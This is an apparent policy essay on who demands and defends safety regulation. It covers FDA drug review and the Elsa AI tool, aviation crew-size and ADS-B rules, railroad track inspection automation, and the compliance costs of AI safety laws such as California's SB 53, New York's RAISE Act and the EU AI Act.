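In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a generative AI tool meant to make its staff more efficient. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said one reviewer had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes (Regulatory Focus, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule*, 2025). This is an anecdote about one task, and even a saving of three days is only about 1% of the ten months the FDA aims to take to review a standard application.

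Some staff told Regulatory Focus that the tool, Elsa, was accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*, Elsa named FDA leaders who had already left. The agency had also missed several review deadlines that year, after layoffs that included review staff.

The FDA has continued to expand its use of AI. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) reported that more than 70% of staff were using Elsa and that the agency had added AI agents for reviews and inspections. The share of staff using Elsa doesn't show how much time it saves. Makary and the agency's chief AI officer have since left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes a former official's doubts about who now leads the work.

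Drug makers can use similar tools to draft their applications, and the largest gain may come from avoiding delay. OTA reported that firms filed 1,141 amendments to 68 applications submitted in 1984 and 1985, about 17 each, and that each amendment allowed the FDA to extend its review by up to 180 days. A program that finds missing data before the firm applies could therefore be worth far more than the wages it saves.

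But faster reading will not remove every delay. Carpenter and colleagues argue that officials wait partly because a mistake would damage the FDA's reputation. If so, officials may keep waiting even when a machine has summarised the evidence in minutes. They would also have to answer for any error the machine made.

Drug makers pay for quick, predictable FDA reviews, and staff shortages make that bargain less valuable. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and that drug developers were finding it harder to deal with. The following month, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. Drug makers therefore have reason to want the FDA to hire more people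 as well as use more AI.

### The cost of human trials

Software can help write up a trial, but the firm must still recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. The last phase of trials before a firm applies for approval often takes more than a year. Firms also pay for the drugs that fail. In the early 1970s, fewer than one in ten of the compounds that entered human trials became products, according to Grabowski and colleagues. If a firm spends $10 million testing each compound and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $100 million. Doubling the success rate would halve that, so AI could save firms far more by picking better compounds than by improving their reports.

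Replacing animal tests offers smaller savings. In 2022 Congress ended the legal requirement to test drugs on animals before testing them on people, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some of these tests with computer models and lab-grown human tissue, starting with antibody drugs. OTA cites an estimate that animal safety tests made up 12% of a new drug's out-of-pocket development cost in 1987.

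Not all spending on trials is a cost of regulation, either, because firms would run some trials even without the law. OTA found that firms were running more and larger trials in the late 1980s than around 1980. The FDA may have expected more evidence, but firms were also selling in more countries, and some trials may have served mainly to familiarise doctors with a drug before its launch.

The US government is also trying to shorten the time before trials begin. In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot programme that pairs drug makers with research institutions to start human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Bilodeau (2026) reported in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* that the United States was losing ground to China in clinical trials.

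### Who has reason to change sides?

Small drug makers have the most to gain from cheaper paperwork, because a firm that applies once a decade cannot spread the cost of a regulatory department over many drugs. But if a small firm spends $50 million on trials and $5 million on paperwork, using AI to cut its paperwork costs by 80% would save it $4 million, about 7% of the total. It would still have to raise money for the trials or sell the drug to a larger company.

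Large firms would lose a little of their advantage in dealing with the FDA but keep most of the protection that expensive trials give them. They also gain from faster reviews, so they have reason to want quicker approval without giving up the standards. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, takes a similar position. In July, Delaney (2026) argued on its behalf in *How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners* that drug development could become much more efficient without lowering the standards that earn public trust. The industry wanted much the same from the 1992 fee deal, so the Chamber's position is not a sign that AI has changed anyone's mind.

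Contract research firms, which run trials for drug makers, may have a stronger interest in the approval rules than their clients do, because most of their work comes from the requirement to test drugs on people. AI could take over some of the report writing they charge for. They could welcome software that makes trials cheaper, since clients might then order more, but they would have reason to oppose a law that made trials unnecessary.

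## Who asks for aviation safety rules, and who defends them when automation removes jobs?

Drug makers came to value strict approval partly because it reassured doctors. Similarly, the young American aviation industry asked Congress for a law regulating it because many people were afraid to fly. Decades later, pilots and flight engineers defended rules that required airlines to employ them.

### Why the aviation industry asked for the 1926 law

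In the early 1920s the federal government did not license pilots or check that planes were safe. According to an essay from the Coolidge Foundation, airlines faced a sceptical public, could not get liability insurance and had no network of airports or marked routes. The states were slow to act, and some politicians thought federal rules would intrude on the states' powers.

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to FAA (2012), a history by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, industry leaders had urged the law because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. It also required him to set up air routes and run navigation aids, which amounted to a subsidy.

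An airline could gain from such a law even if its fares stayed the same and no competitor suffered. Suppose that it earns a margin of *m* on each of *q* passengers. The rule costs it a fixed amount *F* and *v* per passenger, and brings in *n* more passengers. The airline gains if

(*m* − *v*) × (*q* + *n*) − *F* > *m* × *q*

An airline that carries 10,000 passengers a year and makes $10 on each earns $100,000. If a safety rule costs it $20,000 plus $1 per passenger, it needs about 13,300 passengers to earn as much as before. With 15,000, it earns $115,000.

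A careful airline would have struggled to win passengers' trust on its own, because travellers could not inspect an engine and a crash on one airline could frighten them away from all the others. A federal certificate dealt with both problems, as long as every airline needed one.

Established firms may also have wanted licensing because it shuts out operators with old planes and low fares, as Stigler would have expected. But the market in 1926 was so small that attracting new passengers probably mattered more to them than competing for existing ones.

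### The rule that aircraft broadcast their position

Later rules required equipment, and its cost was shared unevenly. Since 2020, aircraft in most busy US airspace have had to broadcast their position with a system called ADS-B Out (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). A matching receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots the aircraft around them.

An airline can spread the price of such equipment over far more people than a private owner can. Suppose a device costs $50,000 in an airliner and $5,000 in a small private plane, and lasts ten years in either. The airliner flies 3,000 hours a year with 150 passengers, so the device costs about one cent per passenger per hour of flight. The private plane flies 100 hours a year, so its owner pays $5 an hour and has no customers to pass the cost on to.

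On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not write the rules, had already recommended making receivers compulsory, and it repeated the recommendation after the crash. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill to require them. The House passed its own version, the ALERT Act, in April 2026.

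On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a compromise on the ROTOR Act. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that aircraft required to broadcast their position would also need a working receiver by the end of 2031. Larger aircraft would need built-in systems with visual and audible alerts, while some others could use portable devices, according to Daleo (2026) in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*. Portable devices would spare some owners the price of a permanent installation. Leaders expected to include the measure in a larger year-end package, which both chambers still had to pass and the president still had to sign.

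The hardest dispute was over the armed forces, for whom lost secrecy is a greater burden than the equipment. By 18 November negotiators had agreed on the receivers but not on the military terms (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The final text narrows an exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting, so routine and training flights no longer qualify.

Airports opposed a provision in the House bill that would have limited the use of ADS-B data to identify aircraft and charge their owners without consent, Ryan (2026) reports in *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill*. An owner who has to install a transmitter for safety has good reason to resist paying landing fees because of it. The truck fleets that campaigned for electronic logs had asked for similar limits on how courts could use their data.

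### The flight engineer

The largest pilots' union in the United States, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), supports compulsory ADS-B In receivers. In October 2026 it listed them among its priorities for the next four years, along with keeping two pilots in every cockpit (Ryan (2026), in *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*). A minimum crew directly protects pilots' jobs, whereas receivers cost airlines money and create no jobs for pilots. ALPA has fought over crew size since the 1960s, when it defended a third cockpit seat.

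On many older airliners, a flight engineer sat behind the two pilots at a panel of gauges and switches, watching the engines and managing the fuel, electrical power, hydraulic pressure and cabin air. Manufacturers then automated much of this work. The new systems switched pumps and generators on their own and alerted the pilots only when something failed, so two people could handle the remaining work.

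Removing the flight engineer cut cockpit jobs by a third. Jets with two-person crews entered US service in the mid-1960s, but ALPA persuaded some airlines to use three-person crews on planes that two could fly. United flew its Boeing 737s with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

In August 1980 the FAA certified a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. ALPA objected and planned a walkout for March 1981, but called it off when the Reagan administration agreed to appoint a three-person task force to examine the question. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, chaired the task force, and the other members came from NASA and the Air Force.

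*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives the task force's conclusions on crew size. Supporters of a third crew member argued that the workload for two could reach dangerous levels, that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted, and that a third pair of eyes helped to avoid collisions. Airlines and manufacturers replied that a flight engineer with little to do became bored and distracted the pilots.

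Each side had statistics on crew size. Boeing found that jets with two-person crews had the better safety record, after excluding accidents it judged unrelated to the crew. R.K. Hinz of Western Airlines used the NTSB's findings on causes instead and got the opposite result. United and ALPA had reported in 1969 that the third crew member spotted significantly more traffic than either pilot, but their study relied on observations by pilots. The task force noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

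In 1980, jets with two-person crews made about 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and US airlines had no fatal accidents in more than four million flights. One year without a fatal accident cannot show which crew size is safer, but it makes it hard to argue that two-person crews were dangerous.

The task force unanimously concluded that a crew of two could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767, then in development. But it accepted some of ALPA's criticisms and recommended that airline pilots help the FAA judge workload in new planes. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called the decision a blow to the union.

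ALPA now accepts two-person crews. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* attributes the union's change of mind to rigorous testing. That is plausible, but by the time the union changed its mind, it had also lost the argument and its members were flying the new planes.

### Is it a safety argument or a job argument?

McLucas and colleagues did not treat either side as cynical, noting that pilots would lose their jobs if needless costs ruined their airlines, and that airlines would lose passengers if understaffed planes crashed. This argument is more convincing for the airlines, because an airline that crashes a plane bears much of the loss, while a flight engineer who gives up an unnecessary job loses a whole salary to save the airline a tiny share of its expenses.

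However, people's motives for making an argument don't determine whether it is true. An engineer who fears losing their job may be right that a busy crew will miss a warning, and may know better than anyone how often that happens. It is more useful to ask whether the safety evidence would persuade someone with no job at stake. To find out, we can set aside what the workers believe, look at evidence such as accident records, simulator trials or counts of defects, and check how accident investigators and independent researchers interpret it.

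Employers need the same treatment, because they save the wages. Their evidence should persuade someone who would not share in the savings.

A union's other positions give some evidence of whether its safety demands are only about jobs. In 1981 ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary, so its demand for one depended at least partly on the facts. Its support for ADS-B In shows that it will campaign for safety measures that create no jobs, though pilots have a personal interest in preventing collisions because they die in them too.

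The test is limited because people without a job at stake may have other reasons to lean one way. The NTSB doesn't pay for the measures it recommends, and a regulator fears blame for a crash more than blame for high fares. Even if the test shows that a safety gain is real, a regulator must still decide whether it is worth the money.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of two pilots sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines could then employ fewer pilots on long flights that carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest. A further step would leave only one pilot in the plane for the whole flight.

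EASA commissioned research on both ideas. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared a lone pilot with a normal crew, using interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. They looked at what would happen to each of the crew's tasks, and at emergencies such as engine failures and a loss of cabin pressure.

The two pilots normally check each other's work, and the researchers concluded that current technology could not replace this for every decision. In one simulated flight, a lone pilot picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The sensors they reviewed also could not detect a sick or unconscious pilot as reliably as a colleague can. An earlier simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice.

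A second pilot woken to help can be groggy for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people stay alert for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat for 120 to 150 minutes, although healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

The evidence was mixed. The simulator trials did not show that grogginess harmed the crew's performance, but they had few participants. The manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to use, so the researchers could not judge how well the systems would work.

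EASA concluded that researchers could not sufficiently show that one pilot was as safe as two "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference". AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further. EASA has put off a decision on reduced crews until 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

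The unions' position has independent support, since researchers with no cockpit jobs to protect reached a similar conclusion. But the unions go further than the evidence. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, cited the European research when it told the UN's aviation agency that the risks were "beyond tolerable levels". The researchers had found only that nobody could yet show equal safety.

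ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* also accuses supporters of single-pilot flight of gambling with safety to cut costs. It cites research by NASA and the FAA in which lone pilots made more errors. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA and the FAA studied different crew sizes partly to find automation that could help two pilots and might eventually allow smaller crews.

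If manufacturers build a cockpit that resolves EASA's objections, the unions will face the question ALPA faced in 1981. A union that cares only about safety should then accept the change, but one that also wants to protect jobs will look for new objections.

### Who should inspect railway track?

The American railroad industry is having a similar dispute, but regulators have already let railroads reduce the human work. Federal rules dating from 1971 require inspectors to look at most busy track twice a week. Machines can now measure the track's shape from a moving train, including the distance between the rails and whether they are level, and railroads have long wanted to use them in place of some of these inspections.

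The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has changed its position on automated track inspection several times. It approved trials from 2018 and let one railroad, BNSF, expand its own in 2021. AII's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, an article by a group that favours the technology, reports that the FRA then turned down similar requests and that a federal appeals court found its reasons for refusing BNSF "arbitrary and capricious". An advisory committee met 11 times and closed without agreement in March 2024. FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* describes a safety rule the FRA proposed later that year, which would have made railroads use the machines while ensuring that they did not eliminate jobs.

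In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month and add monthly machine inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December 2025, allowing one visual inspection a week for five years. The machines must cover the main track at least monthly, and a railroad must go back to two visual inspections a week if the machines find more than two defects per 100 miles. The threshold for the most serious defects is one per 1,000 miles.

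Fewer visits mean that a defect can go unnoticed for longer. If a defect appears at a random moment, inspectors come at regular intervals and they miss nothing, the average wait is half the gap between visits:

| Schedule | Average wait before an inspector sees a new defect |
|---|---|
| Twice a week (the old rule) | 1.75 days |
| Once a week (the FRA's decision) | 3.5 days |
| Twice a month (the railroads' request) | About 7.6 days |

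The machines shorten the wait only for defects they can measure, and running them monthly shortens it only if inspectors tend to miss those defects.

#### What the defect counts show

The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the track workers' union, says inspection machines can detect only 26% of track defects. The machines do not look for rotten ties, loose fasteners or washed-out ballast, the stone bed under the track. The union's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports that in the first month of reduced inspections, people found about 3,573 defects and machines found about 454, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The railroads have claimed that machines find 200 defects for every one that inspectors find.

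These ratios can differ so widely because they depend on which defects are counted. The records that two railroads submitted before reducing their inspections show this. BMWED published the totals. "Geometry" here means faults in the track's shape, which the machines measure.

| | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
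| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

The machines found more than four times as many geometry defects as the inspectors on BNSF and about twice as many on Union Pacific. But about 98% of the defects the inspectors found were of other kinds. On BNSF, the inspectors also found at least 42 of the most serious geometry defects, compared with 10 for the machines. A neutral reader would conclude that the two methods mostly find different defects, which supports using both. The counts do not show how much safety a railroad loses by sending an inspector once a week instead of twice.

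Derailments would be better evidence, but there are few of them and their causes are hard to determine. BMWED points to three on Union Pacific's territory in a little over a month, but does not say how many there would normally be. Four trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern received permission to cut inspections there. The railroad told the local newspaper that it had not yet cut any inspections (Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026)). If that is correct, the new rule did not cause those accidents.

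#### Who finds each side persuasive

Track workers have a reason to defend the old rule because their jobs depend on how often the law requires an in-person inspection. They also have some support from people whose jobs don't depend on it. In a letter to the FRA published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), senators quoted the NTSB's view, after a fatal 2021 derailment in Montana, that machine inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". An association of state rail safety managers also opposed the railroads' request.

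The unions do not oppose the track inspection machines. TTD, a coalition of transport unions, says in *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025) that it wants the machines used in addition to existing inspection visits, and that no federal rule stops railroads from running them as often as they like. This is a good reply to railroads that present their request as purely about safety. The unions are also asking the railroads to pay for both methods, which protects every inspector's job.

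The railroads argued that fewer visits would also reduce injuries to inspectors and free them to work on riskier stretches of track. The FRA told railroads that wanted credit for fewer injuries to propose a measure and supply the data. The union says the first reports contained no approved measure.

Union Pacific, BNSF and CSX had begun using the new schedule by July 2026, and BMWED estimated that it would then cover nearly a third of the track owned by the largest railroads. The union backs the Secure Tracks Act, a bill that would require two visits a week. The FRA plans to use the first year's results to decide whether to allow even fewer visits. Only railroads that cut their inspections can supply useful evidence for that decision, so Norfolk Southern's caution around Altoona will not inform it.

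## What do AI safety rules cost, and how much of the work can AI do?

Pilots and track inspectors do much of their work in person, whereas the work that AI safety laws require mostly happens at a computer: testing a model, writing up the results and telling a regulator when something goes wrong. AI systems can do part of this work, so developers could use their own products to reduce the cost of complying. The savings depend on which tasks the laws require.

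### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, counts as a frontier developer. If its revenue was above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and must meet additional requirements. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

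Frontier developers of any size must publish a report with basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, when they release it. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in immediate danger, developers must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. It describes how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one, and how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Their reports on new models must summarise the tests they ran for the risk of catastrophe. About every three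 months, they also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models inside the company.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. A company chooses its own tests and safeguards and must then follow them, so it partly decides how much they cost. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have required outside audits from 2030, once enough auditors existed. The final law instead requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

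New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The bill the New York State Senate (2026) published in January has the same thresholds as California's law and nearly the same framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and share the running costs of the state office that enforces the law. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

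The European Union's AI Act applies to every general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Developers can follow an official code of practice to show that they comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's law calls for public reports, whereas the European ones go to regulators.

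| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| **Models covered** | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | All general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ |
| **Test of company size** | $500 million revenue for most duties | $500 million revenue for most duties | None |
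| **Safety framework** | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly | Risk assessment, which a code of practice spells out |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Security** | Described in the framework | Described in the framework | Adequate protection required |

Companies were doing much of this work before the laws passed. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A company can also meet the reporting duty through the safety report it already publishes with a new model. As with the textile mills that would have bought new machines anyway, the rule adds only the cost of work that a company would otherwise have skipped.

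### Do the thresholds still catch the right models?

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

Whether those models fall outside the law depends on how it counts training compute. California and New York count the original training run and any training the developer does later, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers). backslashN (2026), a forum user, reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has confirmed its figure includes the later training too. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore appear to fall outside the state laws.

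Because later training counts toward the total, updates can push a model over the law's compute threshold. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so the law does not apply. Another 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning for the next version brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes the new version a frontier model even if it is only slightly better.

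Under SB 53, a developer that has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, but its framework, release reports and incident reports need to cover only models above that threshold. A company that keeps every model below the threshold has no duties under the law, however much it earns. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

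The European threshold would cover a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. According to the AI Act's preamble, the total includes the computing used for the original training run, for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. The threshold is also less rigid, because a developer can argue that a model above it shouldn't be covered, and the European Commission can decide to cover a model below it.

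Anthropic wants American thresholds to move the same way. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a 10²⁵ threshold for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

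A legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations goes out of date in two opposite ways. O'Keefe and Frazier report that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so only rich companies could reach the threshold. If computing becomes half as expensive, $50 million is enough, and the law begins to cover smaller firms. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build capable models with fewer operations. If a new method needs a third of the operations, a model that once took 2.4 × 10²⁶ would take 8 × 10²⁵, and it would be just as capable but outside the law.

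Adding a dollar threshold solves only the problem of rules covering small firms. The original RAISE Act covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended version uses a revenue threshold instead, as California's law does, and exempts smaller developers from most duties.

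O'Keefe and Frazier also describe proposals to regulate companies according to their total spending on AI research or computing. An efficient training run would not exempt a company from such a rule. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

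From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on changes to the state's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can check who is covered. Developers usually keep the amount of computation they use in training secret from competitors, so outsiders have had to estimate it, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that their estimates were too high. Revenue and spending are easier to audit, but they are worse indicators of how dangerous a particular model is.

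### How far to trust the cost estimates

The published estimates are forecasts. They do not record what any frontier developer has spent, and several concern other rules.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or running very large computing clusters, should report to it every quarter. It expected at most 15 companies to report, and estimated that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides that total by 15 to get 333 hours per company, the lowest average the department's numbers allow. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours. Three trade groups, some of whose members might have had to report, told the department that its total was much too low.

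Official estimates of this kind are often poor. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review covered 200 estimates, of which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Many agencies simply rely on their own analysts' judgment.

California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of new privacy regulations, including a duty to assess the risks of processing personal data. After talking to people in the industry, they estimated that each business would need 120 hours in the first year. At an average of $56.40 an hour for a mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768. Rinehart objects that many small firms would have to hire consultants at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760. These estimates are weak evidence about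 the handful of companies that train frontier models, because the regulations could apply to as many as 52,000 ordinary businesses.

Rinehart works for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. He tried another method, asking the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and guess the hours. For the Commerce Department's rule, ChatGPT guessed 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Most of the guesses were above the official figures, especially for later years, so he concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs.

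The exercise doesn't support that conclusion. The chatbots had read the rules but had no records from any company that had followed them. They were trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Claude's guess was four times ChatGPT's, which was below the official estimate.

Rinehart used the same method on the RAISE Act in June 2025, before New York rewrote it. The chatbots' guesses ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), he applied it to a bill on automated decisions in hiring, housing and other fields. The estimated cost to one company over ten years ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13-fold difference. Rinehart acknowledges that the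 spread reflects uncertainty about what the bill would have required.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or up to €400,000 for some types. Both figures are upper limits, and Marino and Lane have reason to quote high ones because they are arguing for automation. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models.

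| Rule | Estimated burden on each company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule | 333 hours a year or more | Officials' judgment |
| The same rule | 280–1,140 hours in the first year | Chatbots' guesses |
| California's privacy risk assessments | 120 hours in the first year | Talks with industry |
| RAISE Act before the amendment | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year | Chatbots' guesses |
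| EU AI Act | Up to €400,000 for some types of system | Estimates that Marino and Lane cite |

Even the highest figure for the RAISE Act is small for a frontier developer. At $250 an hour, the highest average wage in any of the chatbots' estimates for this kind of work, 2,810 hours cost about $700,000. Anthropic spends that much on computing roughly every ten minutes. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as a "large" developer, the cost is 0.14% of revenue.

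New York's fee could cost developers more than the paperwork does. If the state office costs $5 million a year and five developers split that equally, each pays $1 million a year.

The hours also leave out most substantive costs. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing during one week in July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If half of the company's computing budget goes to research, that 6% comes to about $300 million a quarter, hundreds of times the cost of the paperwork. Anthropic chooses how much safety work to do, so this is not the cost of any law. But a law that required a fixed amount of testing would impose costs of this kind, and a company trying to save money would cut those costs first.

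### Will compliance costs fall to almost nothing?

Ohm expects AI to bring the cost of compliance paperwork close to zero. He argues that most compliance work is a simpler form of legal work, and that AI already does some legal work well. In randomised trials, law students who used AI tools worked faster and did better on most tasks. He goes through the obligations in the EU AI Act, such as summarising training data, documenting a system's design and training staff, and concludes that AI could do all or part of each.

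He also expects courts to take AI's abilities into account. A German group called LAION had built a list of billions of online images, which other developers used to train image generators. European law lets copyright owners opt out of such uses, but only in a "machine readable" way. Some owners had objected only in ordinary English, in their websites' terms of service. Ohm reports that a trial court in Hamburg accepted these objections, reasoning that AI models can now read such terms. If other courts agree, companies might have to use AI to meet some of their obligations.

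O'Keefe and Frazier agree with much of this but expect more of the cost to remain, partly because Ohm defines it more narrowly and doesn't count changes to a company's products or conduct. He also accepts that some of the remaining work will be hard to automate. AI agents cost money to run, vague rules are hard for any software to apply, and a law may require people to consult each other, as when a board has to review a decision.

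The table divides the tasks by how much of each AI could do. The judgments follow O'Keefe and Frazier, with some additions.

| Task | How much AI can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports, frameworks and staff training | Most | Someone has to approve the text and answer for it |
| Following changes in the law | Most | Deciding what an ambiguous rule means |
| Running automated tests on a model | Most | Choosing the tests and paying for the computing |
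| Watching for incidents | Part | Deciding whether an event meets the legal definition |
| Protecting model weights | Part | Guarding buildings, hardware and key staff |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | Part | Work by human experts, where a rule or good practice calls for it |
| Reviews that the law reserves for people | None | All of it |
| Waiting periods | None | All of it, including sales lost in the meantime |
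| Regulators' fees | None | All of it |

The state laws require few of the tasks in the bottom rows. Neither California nor New York makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model or sets a minimum number of human reviewers. Compliance is therefore unusually easy to automate, and would be much harder to automate under a law that copied drug approval.

A simple formula shows why the last few tasks matter so much. If AI can do a share *a* of the work at a fraction *r* of the old cost, the cost that remains is

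(1 − *a*) + *a* × *r*

Suppose AI does 80% of the work at 1% of the cost. Then 20.8% of the original cost remains, and almost all of it is for the work people still do. If AI does only half the work at the same 1% of the cost, 50.5% remains.

Cheaper AI would barely change the total cost. In the example where AI does 80% of the work, a further tenfold fall in its price would reduce the remaining cost from 20.8% to about 20.1% of the original. Large further savings would have to come from enabling AI to do more of the tasks, or from writing rules with fewer tasks that only people can do.

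### How well does AI do the work?

Some companies already use AI for compliance. Ohm cites reports from 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. O'Keefe and Frazier note that some frontier developers use AI to attack their own models as part of safety testing. They also list companies that sell AI tools for tracking legislation, turning rules into company procedures and writing to regulators, but warn that the sellers have reason to exaggerate.

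These examples show that companies use the tools, but not how often the tools are wrong. Ohm gives no error rate for compliance work. He tells sceptics that if AI proves too unreliable for simple paperwork, the case for regulating it is stronger. That may be a good argument for regulation, but in that case companies would still have to pay people to do the work.

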